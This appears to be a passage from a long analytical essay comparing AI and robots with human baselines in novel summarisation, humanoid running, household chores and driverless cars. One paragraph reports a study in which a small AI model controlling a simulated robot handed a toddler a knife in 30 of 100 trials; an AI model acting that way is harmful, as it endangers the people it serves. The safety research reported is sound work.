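The human standard in this study is also questionable. Many people edit a Wikipedia summary, often over years, and it may spread its coverage evenly across the chapters more because of their habits than because of good judgement about the story. An ending often deserves extra space because it explains what came before. But readers in Kim and colleagues' study also found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasised the ending, so the evidence for this fault doesn't come only from the comparison with Wikipedia.

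The matching of sentences to chapters was also imperfect. GPT-OSS 120b had an F1 of 80 out of 100 against two expert annotators on four novels. If the errors were spread evenly through the books, they would make a difference between people and models harder to see but would not create one. Four novels are too few to show that the errors were spread evenly.

The novels were old enough to be out of copyright, so the models' training data probably included them and discussions of them. The models evidently used the text when they had it, because 23 per cent of their sentences matched no chapter without it, compared with 5 per cent with the text and the same basic instructions. But this doesn't show how well they would summarise a book that was not in their training data.

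### Following the plot of a new novel

A summary tests whether a model has understood the story and chosen well what to include. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests only understanding, which is also the focus of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's novel-reading challenge to AI. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of statements about 67 novels, 63 of which were published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote the pairs, each with one true and one false statement about the same point.

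An example on the NoCha website comes from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true statement is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She cannot because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison, which a model could easily miss if it relied on the scenes where characters call it a key.

The model receives the whole book and judges each statement separately. It gets credit only if it judges both statements in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8 per cent. For six of the books, other readers judged 97.4 per cent of single statements correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would have got about 95 per cent of pairs right.

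The models did worst when they had to connect distant parts of the story. On average, they got 59.8 per cent of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to judge them, and 41.6 per cent when the answer depended on the whole book. GPT-4o gained surprisingly little from having the full text. On almost the same set of pairs, it scored 58 per cent with the whole book and 51 per cent with just 50 short excerpts that a search program picked.

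A system called MiA-RAG has the best NoCha score, 65.1 per cent, in Wizwand's online list of results, *SOTA Long narrative understanding QA benchmarks and papers with code*. Nobody appears to have published a score for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models could do far better, given how much models have improved at other kinds of reasoning since 2024.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on a novel's plot, the makeup of its fictional world and how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the average length of the novels in NoCha. The study came out in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models either.

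In these tests, a longer book may also be more complicated. Fiction.liveBench separates length from complexity by cutting each story to several shorter lengths while keeping the details needed for the answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories, and each model answers them at every length. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the test covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only up to 192,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the million-token context window that Google advertised.

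### Why researchers need new books

Researchers call it contamination when a model has already learned a famous novel during training. To measure how well models can summarise books from memory, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, first giving them only the title and author, and separately giving them the full text with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge.

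Each model wrote five summaries of each book from the full text and five from memory, and both models judged all 25 pairings for completeness. The summaries from the full text won for most books. But for *Ulysses* the summaries from memory usually won, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* some combinations of writer and judge favoured the ones from memory in nearly every pairing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model working from memory avoids getting lost in the middle of a very long text.

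The judges looked for completeness, not accuracy, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favour. Gemini also sometimes failed to finish its summary of *The Divine Comedy* when given the full text, which helped the summary written from memory win. Even so, a high score on a classic is weak evidence that a model can summarise a book by reading it.

Disguising a famous book doesn't stop a model from recognising it. The benchmark ∞Bench replaces the names of main characters, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. Published reference summaries also get into training data. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of summaries from BookSum, an older collection based on classics, it completed several of them.

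Testing on new books avoids this problem for a while. Chang and colleagues found reviews of their 100 books online, but no summaries. However, novels from 2023 and 2024 are now old enough that current models may have been trained on discussions of them. Kim and colleagues also published their summaries with the readers' corrections, so a developer could accidentally train on them. A fair test of a late-2026 model needs books from the past few months.

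### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have compared late-2026 models with people who read and summarised the same unseen book. The newest large comparison, by Liu and colleagues, used models from the first half of 2026.

Wu and colleagues' 2021 design is still a good starting point, because two people read each book and could judge each other's summaries as well as the models'. A new version would need books published after the models' training data ended, and the models should have no access to the web. Before seeing any other summaries, the readers should list the events and themes that a good summary must include. Otherwise they might read a fluent summary and assume that whatever it left out was unimportant. All the summaries should be about the same length, and the readers should judge them without knowing who wrote them.

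The organisers would also have to decide how much help each side gets. A person could write from memory or with the book open. A model could answer a single request or work as an agent that rereads chapters and checks its draft against the text. The agent setup is closer to how a careful editor works, but nearly all published results come from simpler ones.

Such a test would not be very expensive. If each reader spent about seven hours reading, two hours writing and 11 hours checking claims, a test with 40 books and two readers per book would take about 1,600 hours. At the $18 to $30 an hour that Karpinska and colleagues paid their readers, paying them would cost roughly $30,000 to $50,000.

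## Robots that run, and robots that do housework

Robot agility covers two abilities that have improved at very different speeds. One is moving the body, which includes running, keeping balance and getting up after a fall. The other is handling objects, especially in places the robot has not seen before. Forecasting surveys cover them in separate questions, one about a two-legged robot in a 5 km race and one about folding laundry. By late 2026 the fastest running robots had beaten human world records, while the best system in a leading household challenge still failed more than half of its attempts at simulated chores.

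### Past the world record in a year

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished, and falls were frequent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner's time was 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, a slow jog for a person. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that operators had to guide the robots throughout the race.

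More than 100 teams took part in Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2026. Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control. That beat the men's record of 57:20, set a month earlier by the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo. Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) reports that nearly half of the robots ran without remote control.

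The rules favoured autonomy. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that the fastest robot on the course was another Lightning, which finished in 48:19 under remote control. The multiplier raised its time to about 57:59, behind the autonomous winner and slightly behind Kiplimo.

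The robots also had help that a human runner doesn't get, such as battery swaps. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded its swaps, rule violations and penalties. Even so, one robot fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026).

Robots then raced over shorter distances in August, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The table lists the half-marathon alongside results from Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) and Zhang, Tao and Sun's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026).

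| Distance | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | over 12 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

A world record is a much tougher human baseline than the newly hired support agents on Taobao or a crowd worker with two hours to summarise a novel, but it measures only speed. Earlier in the games, another robot ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed just after the finish, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Honor also designed Lightning for running, with legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system (PBS, 2026).

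Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well assume that it has a person's general competence. As with Chollet's example of chess, it is usually safe to infer broader competence from a single skill in a person, but not in a machine.

### Learning to run in a simulator

The program that keeps a running robot upright is usually a small neural network. Many times a second, it receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the body and the robot's intended speed. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and simpler controllers drive the motors towards those targets.

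Engineers typically train this network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program earns a numerical reward for doing what its designers want. Practising on a real robot would take years and wreck a lot of hardware, so the trials take place in a physics simulator, which can run thousands of copies of the robot at once. A simple reward for each moment might be

r = exp(−(v − v\*)² / σ²) − c·E,

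where v is the robot's speed, v\* the speed it should have, σ the tolerance for error, E the energy used and c the weight given to saving it. A fall ends the trial, so the robot earns nothing more. At first the simulated robot falls over immediately. Training makes the movements that earned more reward likelier, and eventually the robot runs.

No simulator matches reality exactly. For example, real motors respond a little late, and real roads are more slippery in some places than others. Engineers therefore randomly vary the friction, limb weights and motor delays between trials, and occasionally shove the simulated robot. A controller that copes with the whole range will probably cope with the real robot too, because the real robot is like one more variation. To teach recovery from falls, engineers can start the simulated robot in random positions on the ground and reward it for standing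 up.

This method suits running because the physics of stiff legs on firm ground is fairly easy to simulate and speed is easy to score. Housework suits it less, because damp towels, half-full bin bags and greasy pans are hard to simulate accurately, and a program can't easily measure whether a bedroom is tidy. At a conference in December 2025, speakers warned that robots capable of backflips often still struggled with stairs or a glass of water (Fortune, 2025).

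### Learning chores from demonstrations

For housework, many developers use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on demonstrations. People record these by teleoperation, steering the robot's arms by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the operator's actions.

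Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one of the best-known of these models, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the average of

log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o, ℓ)

over the demonstrations. Here o stands for the images and the positions of the joints, ℓ for the instruction and a for the short burst of movement that the operator made next. The model thus learns to give a high probability to whatever a person did in that situation. When it runs, π0.5 first writes itself a small task, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it, sending commands to the robot 50 times a second.

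A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that small errors can compound. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, which is likely to make its next movement worse. Two moments can also look alike but require different actions. For example, a robot in front of a closed fridge may be about to fetch the milk or may have just put it back.

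Demonstrations are also expensive to collect. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of them from wheeled robots working in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training its model π0.5. The rest came from other robots, captioned pictures and similar sources.

### Homes the robot has never seen

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had wheels, two arms and simple grippers, and no one controlled it remotely. It had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket, and each task took about two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task and scored the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50 per cent. They judged that π0.5 succeeded consistently, but the average score doesn't show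 how often the robot finished the whole job.

In a more informative experiment, Physical Intelligence varied the number of homes in the training data from three to 104. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved as the number rose. On the few chores tested, the model trained on 104 homes did about as well as a version that had trained in the test homes themselves. The company still called the model "far from perfect".

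Other researchers have found π0.5 much less dependable. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 20 trials on each of 12 tabletop tasks, including storage, food preparation and tool use. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7 per cent of the trials, and the researchers' own model succeeded in 57.9 per cent.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) shows how much the wording of a request can matter. When the instruction was to put a doll in a basket or a computer mouse on a plate, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. When it had to work out which object a child sleeps with, or which one controls a cursor, it failed all 20. It also failed all 20 trials that depended on a comparison, such as choosing the smallest object. A rival system, Pigey, passed every one of these tests.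 Both studies come from people promoting a competitor to π0.5, who may have set up their own system more carefully, but that is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model shows the first signs of recombining skills it learned separately, such as by using unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. The Decoder questioned how new one of the tasks, putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, was to the model, because a public collection of robot recordings includes an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The company considers those recordings quite different from the task. This is the robotic version of the contamination that makes *Ulysses* a poor test of summarising.

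The company's models also do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot ran by itself 92 per cent of the time at a commercial cleaner. According to Physical Intelligence, the robot's maker, Weave Robotics, has remote specialists who step in when it needs help. In an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8 per cent is about 38 minutes of human help. If the interruptions never overlapped, one person could look after a dozen robots. That may be good enough for a laundry business, but a household might not want a stranger watching through the robot's cameras.

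The same model packaged 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Without a figure for a human packer handling the same items, we cannot tell whether that is fast.

### A hundred chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests simulated robots on longer chores. It builds on *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a collection of 1,000 activities. *BEHAVIOR-1K* surveyed 1,461 people about how much they wanted a robot to do various jobs for them, and the average answer was only 5.16 on a scale from 1 to 10.

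*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which had 100 tasks in seven simulated houses, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Entrants received 200 recordings of each task, made by people teleoperating the simulated robot, which has a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras. In the test, the entrant's software controlled the robot. An attempt was a full success if every goal condition was true at the end. Otherwise, its Q-score was the fraction that were true.

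*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the results below. Their team, IF1001, came second in 2026. The time limit is a multiple of the average time the human operators took.

| Entry | Tasks | Time limit | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 1st in 2025 | 50 | 2 × human | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| The North Star, 1st in 2026 | 100 | 1.5 × human | 48.2% | 0.683 |
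| IF1001, 2nd in 2026 | 100 | 1.5 × human | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Cyber, 3rd in 2026 | 100 | 1.5 × human | 39.6% | 0.596 |

The organisers ran each 2026 entry on 20 hidden versions of every task, 2,000 attempts in all, so chance has little effect on these figures. On public versions of the original 50 tasks, He and colleagues' system succeeded in 38.1 per cent of attempts, against 11.2 per cent for the 2025 winner, which had more time, so scores did not rise just because the new tasks were easier.

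Developers' own figures need more care. The Shanghai and Anyverse researchers report 45.4 per cent for their system on the public versions, but Anyverse's entry, which uses the same method, scored 32.0 per cent on the hidden versions in the official table. The paper may describe an improved system. The public versions don't seem inherently easier, since He and colleagues scored almost the same on both.

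The human operators averaged about six minutes per task, but they were using a robot's grippers. A person using their own hands would surely be much faster, so a robot that finishes within the time limit may still be very slow by household standards. There appears to be no published success rate for the operators, which would be the natural human baseline.

Long chores are hard partly because small risks add up. If a robot must get all ten steps of a task right, an overall success rate of 48 per cent corresponds to about 93 per cent per step. Short tasks are already close to solved in simulation. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest of eight two-armed tasks. The entry scored 0.988 on a measure that also covered safety, efficiency and coordination between the arms.

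General-purpose AI models have recently become serious competitors to specialised ones. He and colleagues cite a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It attempted each of the 100 tasks once and completed 37 per cent of them. The margin of error is nearly ten points either way, but the result is close to those of the leading entries. The system was also extremely slow, taking more than 400 minutes per task for preparation and execution together, though the simulated clock evidently didn't count the time the model spent thinking.

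Larchenko and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used their trained model for most of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks on which it had done better in their trials. Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on those 14, compared with 0.108 for the trained model. The gap would be smaller on a random selection of tasks, because the researchers chose these 14 based on Astra's better results.

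BEHAVIOR tests long chores in familiar houses, because each task comes with 200 demonstrations in the same setting. Physical Intelligence's published tests used unfamiliar real homes, but the chores were short. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer simulated test. A language model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

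### Benjie Holson's household Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson found the first robot games, in 2025, disappointing because people want robots to help with chores. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* instead lists everyday feats involving doors, clothes, plastic bags, wet cleaning and delicate work with the fingertips. Holson argued that folding simple laundry happens to be in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, so people who are impressed by it may overestimate what else those techniques can do.

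Physical Intelligence published its attempts in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* in December 2025. Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see almost all of the feats done within three months. He had chosen feats he thought were beyond robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch, but then learned that the company's robots had no force sensors.

The attempts had limits. The company Physical Intelligence says it fine-tuned its latest model for the feats, meaning it gave the model extra training for them. A robot that learns to turn a key this way might still be unable to use a corkscrew. The attempts also involved some shortcuts, such as using a wooden block in place of dog mess, as Koetsier points out in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here's Why*.

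Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* later added a second, harder list of tasks. A robot must help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take a bin bag down some steps and wheel the bin to the kerb, or get into a car and fasten its own seat belt. To claim a medal, a team sends in an uncut video.

### What a video can prove

An uncut video of a robot taking out the rubbish shows that the robot did it once, but not how many earlier attempts failed.

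Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks if the number of trials is small. Suppose a robot fails a fraction f of the time and its trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a failure rate as compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence if it would produce such a good result at least 5 per cent of the time. The highest compatible failure rate is then

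f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Many robotics papers report only five to 20 trials per task, because someone has to put everything back in place after each one. With so few trials, a robot that loads a dishwasher correctly ten times out of ten might still fail about one time in four in the long run.

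The formula also assumes that the developers report every trial. If a robot succeeds 20 per cent of the time and its makers film ten attempts, they have an 89 per cent chance of filming at least one success. Results from He and colleagues show how much selective reporting can raise a success rate. Their system succeeded in 40.9 per cent of attempts in their own tests, but the figure rose to 79.5 per cent when they took the best result for each version of each task from all their past evaluations. They clearly labelled the higher figure as cherry-picked, a label that a company's promotional video does not carry.

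Viewers also need to know whether a person was steering the robot, whether the film is sped up and whether the robot trained in the same room. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does well on the last point, because its system had no specific training for the kitchen where it was shown working. GPT Astra directed a humanoid robot using ready-made skills, such as walking to a place and opening a drawer. The robot threw out spoiled milk and juice, and fetched some medicine that was out of sight when it started. These demonstrations are impressive, but a success rate over 50 kitchens would be far more useful.

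Public competitions at least make failures harder to hide. *真高手不打低端局* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the 2026 games included 21 events set in copies of restaurants, offices and other workplaces. In the restaurant event, a robot had to collect a dish, heat food and make a drink, in that order, within 20 minutes and without skipping a step. In the office event, several teams that had planned to run their robots autonomously failed and missed the final. The article is close to an advertisement for Spirit AI, the company that won the office event, but an advertiser had little reason to invent the task's difficulty.

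### What the coffee test would require

Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home, combines the long chores of BEHAVIOR with the unfamiliar rooms of π0.5's tests. Systems can already do parts of this. π0.5 worked in unfamiliar kitchens, and HomeBody's robot could remember where it had seen things. The Shanghai and Anyverse researchers' robot makes filter coffee in about four minutes. They tested whether it could recover after failing once at either of two steps that involved handling the paper filter. With an added module that used the recent history to correct the next movement, it recovered in 94 of 100 trials at one step and 82 of 100 at the other, compared with 14 and 8 without the module. But that robot had practised with its equipment, and a stranger's kitchen might instead contain a capsule machine, a stovetop pot or a jar of instant coffee.

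Nobody appears to have published an attempt at the full test. A convincing one would need many homes, since a single cup of coffee, like a single video, would prove little. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds in at least 90 per cent of homes, its makers would need 29 successes in 29 homes, or 45 in 46 if they allowed one failure. They would have to choose the homes at random from those that volunteered and run the robot without remote control. They should also set a time limit and report broken cups. For a human baseline, some ten-year-olds could do the same task in the same homes after the week of practice that Adams and colleagues allow.

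The robot would also have to be safe around the people who live there. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description and answered in text, but they often misunderstood what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke mistakes, so the rate in an ordinary home would be much lower.

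### Moravec's paradox and its critics

In the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People often cite this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to explain why a machine can prove theorems but not clear a table.

The usual explanation comes from evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels hard because human brains are not well adapted to it, but it may not be so hard in itself. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox* (NOS4A2, 2024) concludes that mimicking human intelligence is the easy part, because intelligence is one of the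 newest things people do.

Critics object that the paradox depends on which examples people choose. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and some are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Nobody finds these surprising, so people leave them out of the discussion. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, so whatever is easy for one will seem hard for the other. To test the paradox properly, someone would have to choose tasks without knowing how machines do on them, then check whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty.

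*ROSWORLD* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving AI models the same 40 computer tasks in two forms. Five models succeeded in 185 of 200 attempts when they did the tasks on screen. When they had to operate the computer through robot arms, they succeeded 49 times with a single arm that held a probe and 47 times with two robotic hands. So a task can be much harder for a machine when it has to be done physically, even if the intellectual part stays the same.

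The evolutionary explanation fits the races badly, though. Running is far older than language, yet robots now outrun every human, and they began to do so within a few years of the first chatbots that could hold a decent conversation. Racing on a clear road may use only a small part of an animal's ability to move, as a defender of the explanation could reply, but few people predicted that running would be the easy part.

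A better guide to what machines will learn quickly may be whether developers have plenty of data or a good simulator, and an easy way to score the result. Developers have a good simulator for running and an easy way to score it, and they have an enormous amount of text for office work. They have had none of these for handling a wet cloth in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Even that rule doesn't explain the differences between models in the ROSWORLD test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of the 40 tasks on screen but only three with the robotic hands, while GPT-6 Astra completed 28 with the hands.

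## Driving in unfamiliar traffic

A person who learned to drive in Leeds can hire a car in Lisbon and, after a nervous first hour of keeping to the right, get around much as the locals do. Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but the company that runs them prepares for each city before starting service there. Being able to drive is therefore a separate test from being able to drive anywhere a person can, and machines have done much better on the first.

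### Domains and levels

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions its makers designed it to handle. A car whose domain is dry streets in Phoenix is working as designed if it doesn't set off in snow, but it still falls short of drivers in Minneapolis, who drive in snow every winter.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation by what the system does and what it leaves to a person.

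| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Stay alert, ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

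Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the scale in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and says that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

A system's automation level is a poor guide to its driving skill. A shuttle that drives slowly along one quiet street without human supervision is Level 4, while a system that can handle most of a country's roads is only Level 2 if a person has to watch it. Careful forecasts, such as Rodney Brooks's date-specific predictions about self-driving cars, therefore specify the conditions.

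### What a robotaxi relies on

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published far more about its safety than any other robotaxi company. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. These sensors have different weaknesses, so a low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera but not a radar. Tesla relies almost entirely on cameras, which are much cheaper.

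Waymo's cars also use a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Like a local driver who has commuted for years, a car with this map knows that the left lane is about to become a turning lane before it reaches a sign. But someone has to survey the streets first, and the map is wrong as soon as roadworks change the lanes.

A learned driving model predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do and chooses a path. Developers train such models partly on recordings of human driving, much as Physical Intelligence trained its household robots on demonstrations. The British company Wayve trains one large network to turn camera images into driving decisions without a detailed map. This should make it easier to introduce the system in a new city, but it also leaves the car without a detailed map to use when its cameras don't show a lane clearly.

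Waymo says its cars can still contact a remote human agent for information about their surroundings in unusual situations. The agent advises while the car keeps driving itself, whereas in teleoperation a person steers remotely. The crash reports that American companies must file with the government don't distinguish between these kinds of help, so researchers can't tell from them whether a remote person was steering. Waymo says an outside audit found that its programme follows the industry's best practices. Even so, its safety record reflects the work of both the cars and the remote agents, just as the laundry robot's output included the work of the specialists who stepped in.

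### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 82 per cent lower. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

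The table shows how injury crashes of the main types compare.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
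| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo builds the human baseline from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It also adjusts for crashes that drivers never report. A government estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32 per cent, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

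The company has an obvious interest in these choices, so an independent study matters. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that only 22 per cent met this test. Of those, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent.

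Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their judgements against mentions of police involvement. The reports mentioned police for 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 per cent of those they had rejected, so their judgements were sensible if imperfect.

The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo's method gives 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap comes from the human baseline. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 per million miles, or about 4.6 before the allowance for unreported crashes, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two baselines almost match once that allowance is removed. Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area around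 San Francisco, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its baseline towards the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer for those streets. With Teoh and colleagues' lower baseline, Waymo's injury rate would still be 47 per cent below the human one.

### Empty cars, drunk drivers and other objections

A driverless car on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. About half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes studied by Teoh and colleagues were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect of this using crash reports from all the American companies that run automated driving systems (ADS). Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 65.6 per cent of those with human drivers but only 28.1 per cent of those with driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers,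 the figure rose to 43.8 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates.

Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82 per cent lower than the human rate. Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain the lower rate of airbag crashes.

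Jang also found that the reports can make driverless cars look worse than they are, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Treating every tow as a sign of a bad crash would overstate how serious these crashes were.

Another objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they compared Waymo with how people do drive, not how well they could. But sober, attentive drivers seem unlikely to match Waymo, because they would need to have less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cites figures showing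 that alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and tiredness in 2.5 per cent. Even if all of those crashes disappeared, nearly half would remain.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims from people driving recent models. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. Modern safety features therefore explain little of its lead.

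In Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 per cent less often than they ran into the back of a human-driven car, although with only 13 such crashes the true rates might be equal. Waymos ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. These findings don't support some critics' suspicion that cautious robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them, even though rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

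The evidence for human-level driving inside a domain is therefore strong, at least for avoiding crashes on city streets, but it covers only Waymo. IIHS points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless miles, so nobody outside those firms can work out their crash rates.

### Opening a new city

Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. It has since expanded faster. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company enlarged five of its service areas within a week in late October. The added area is about five times the size of San Francisco.

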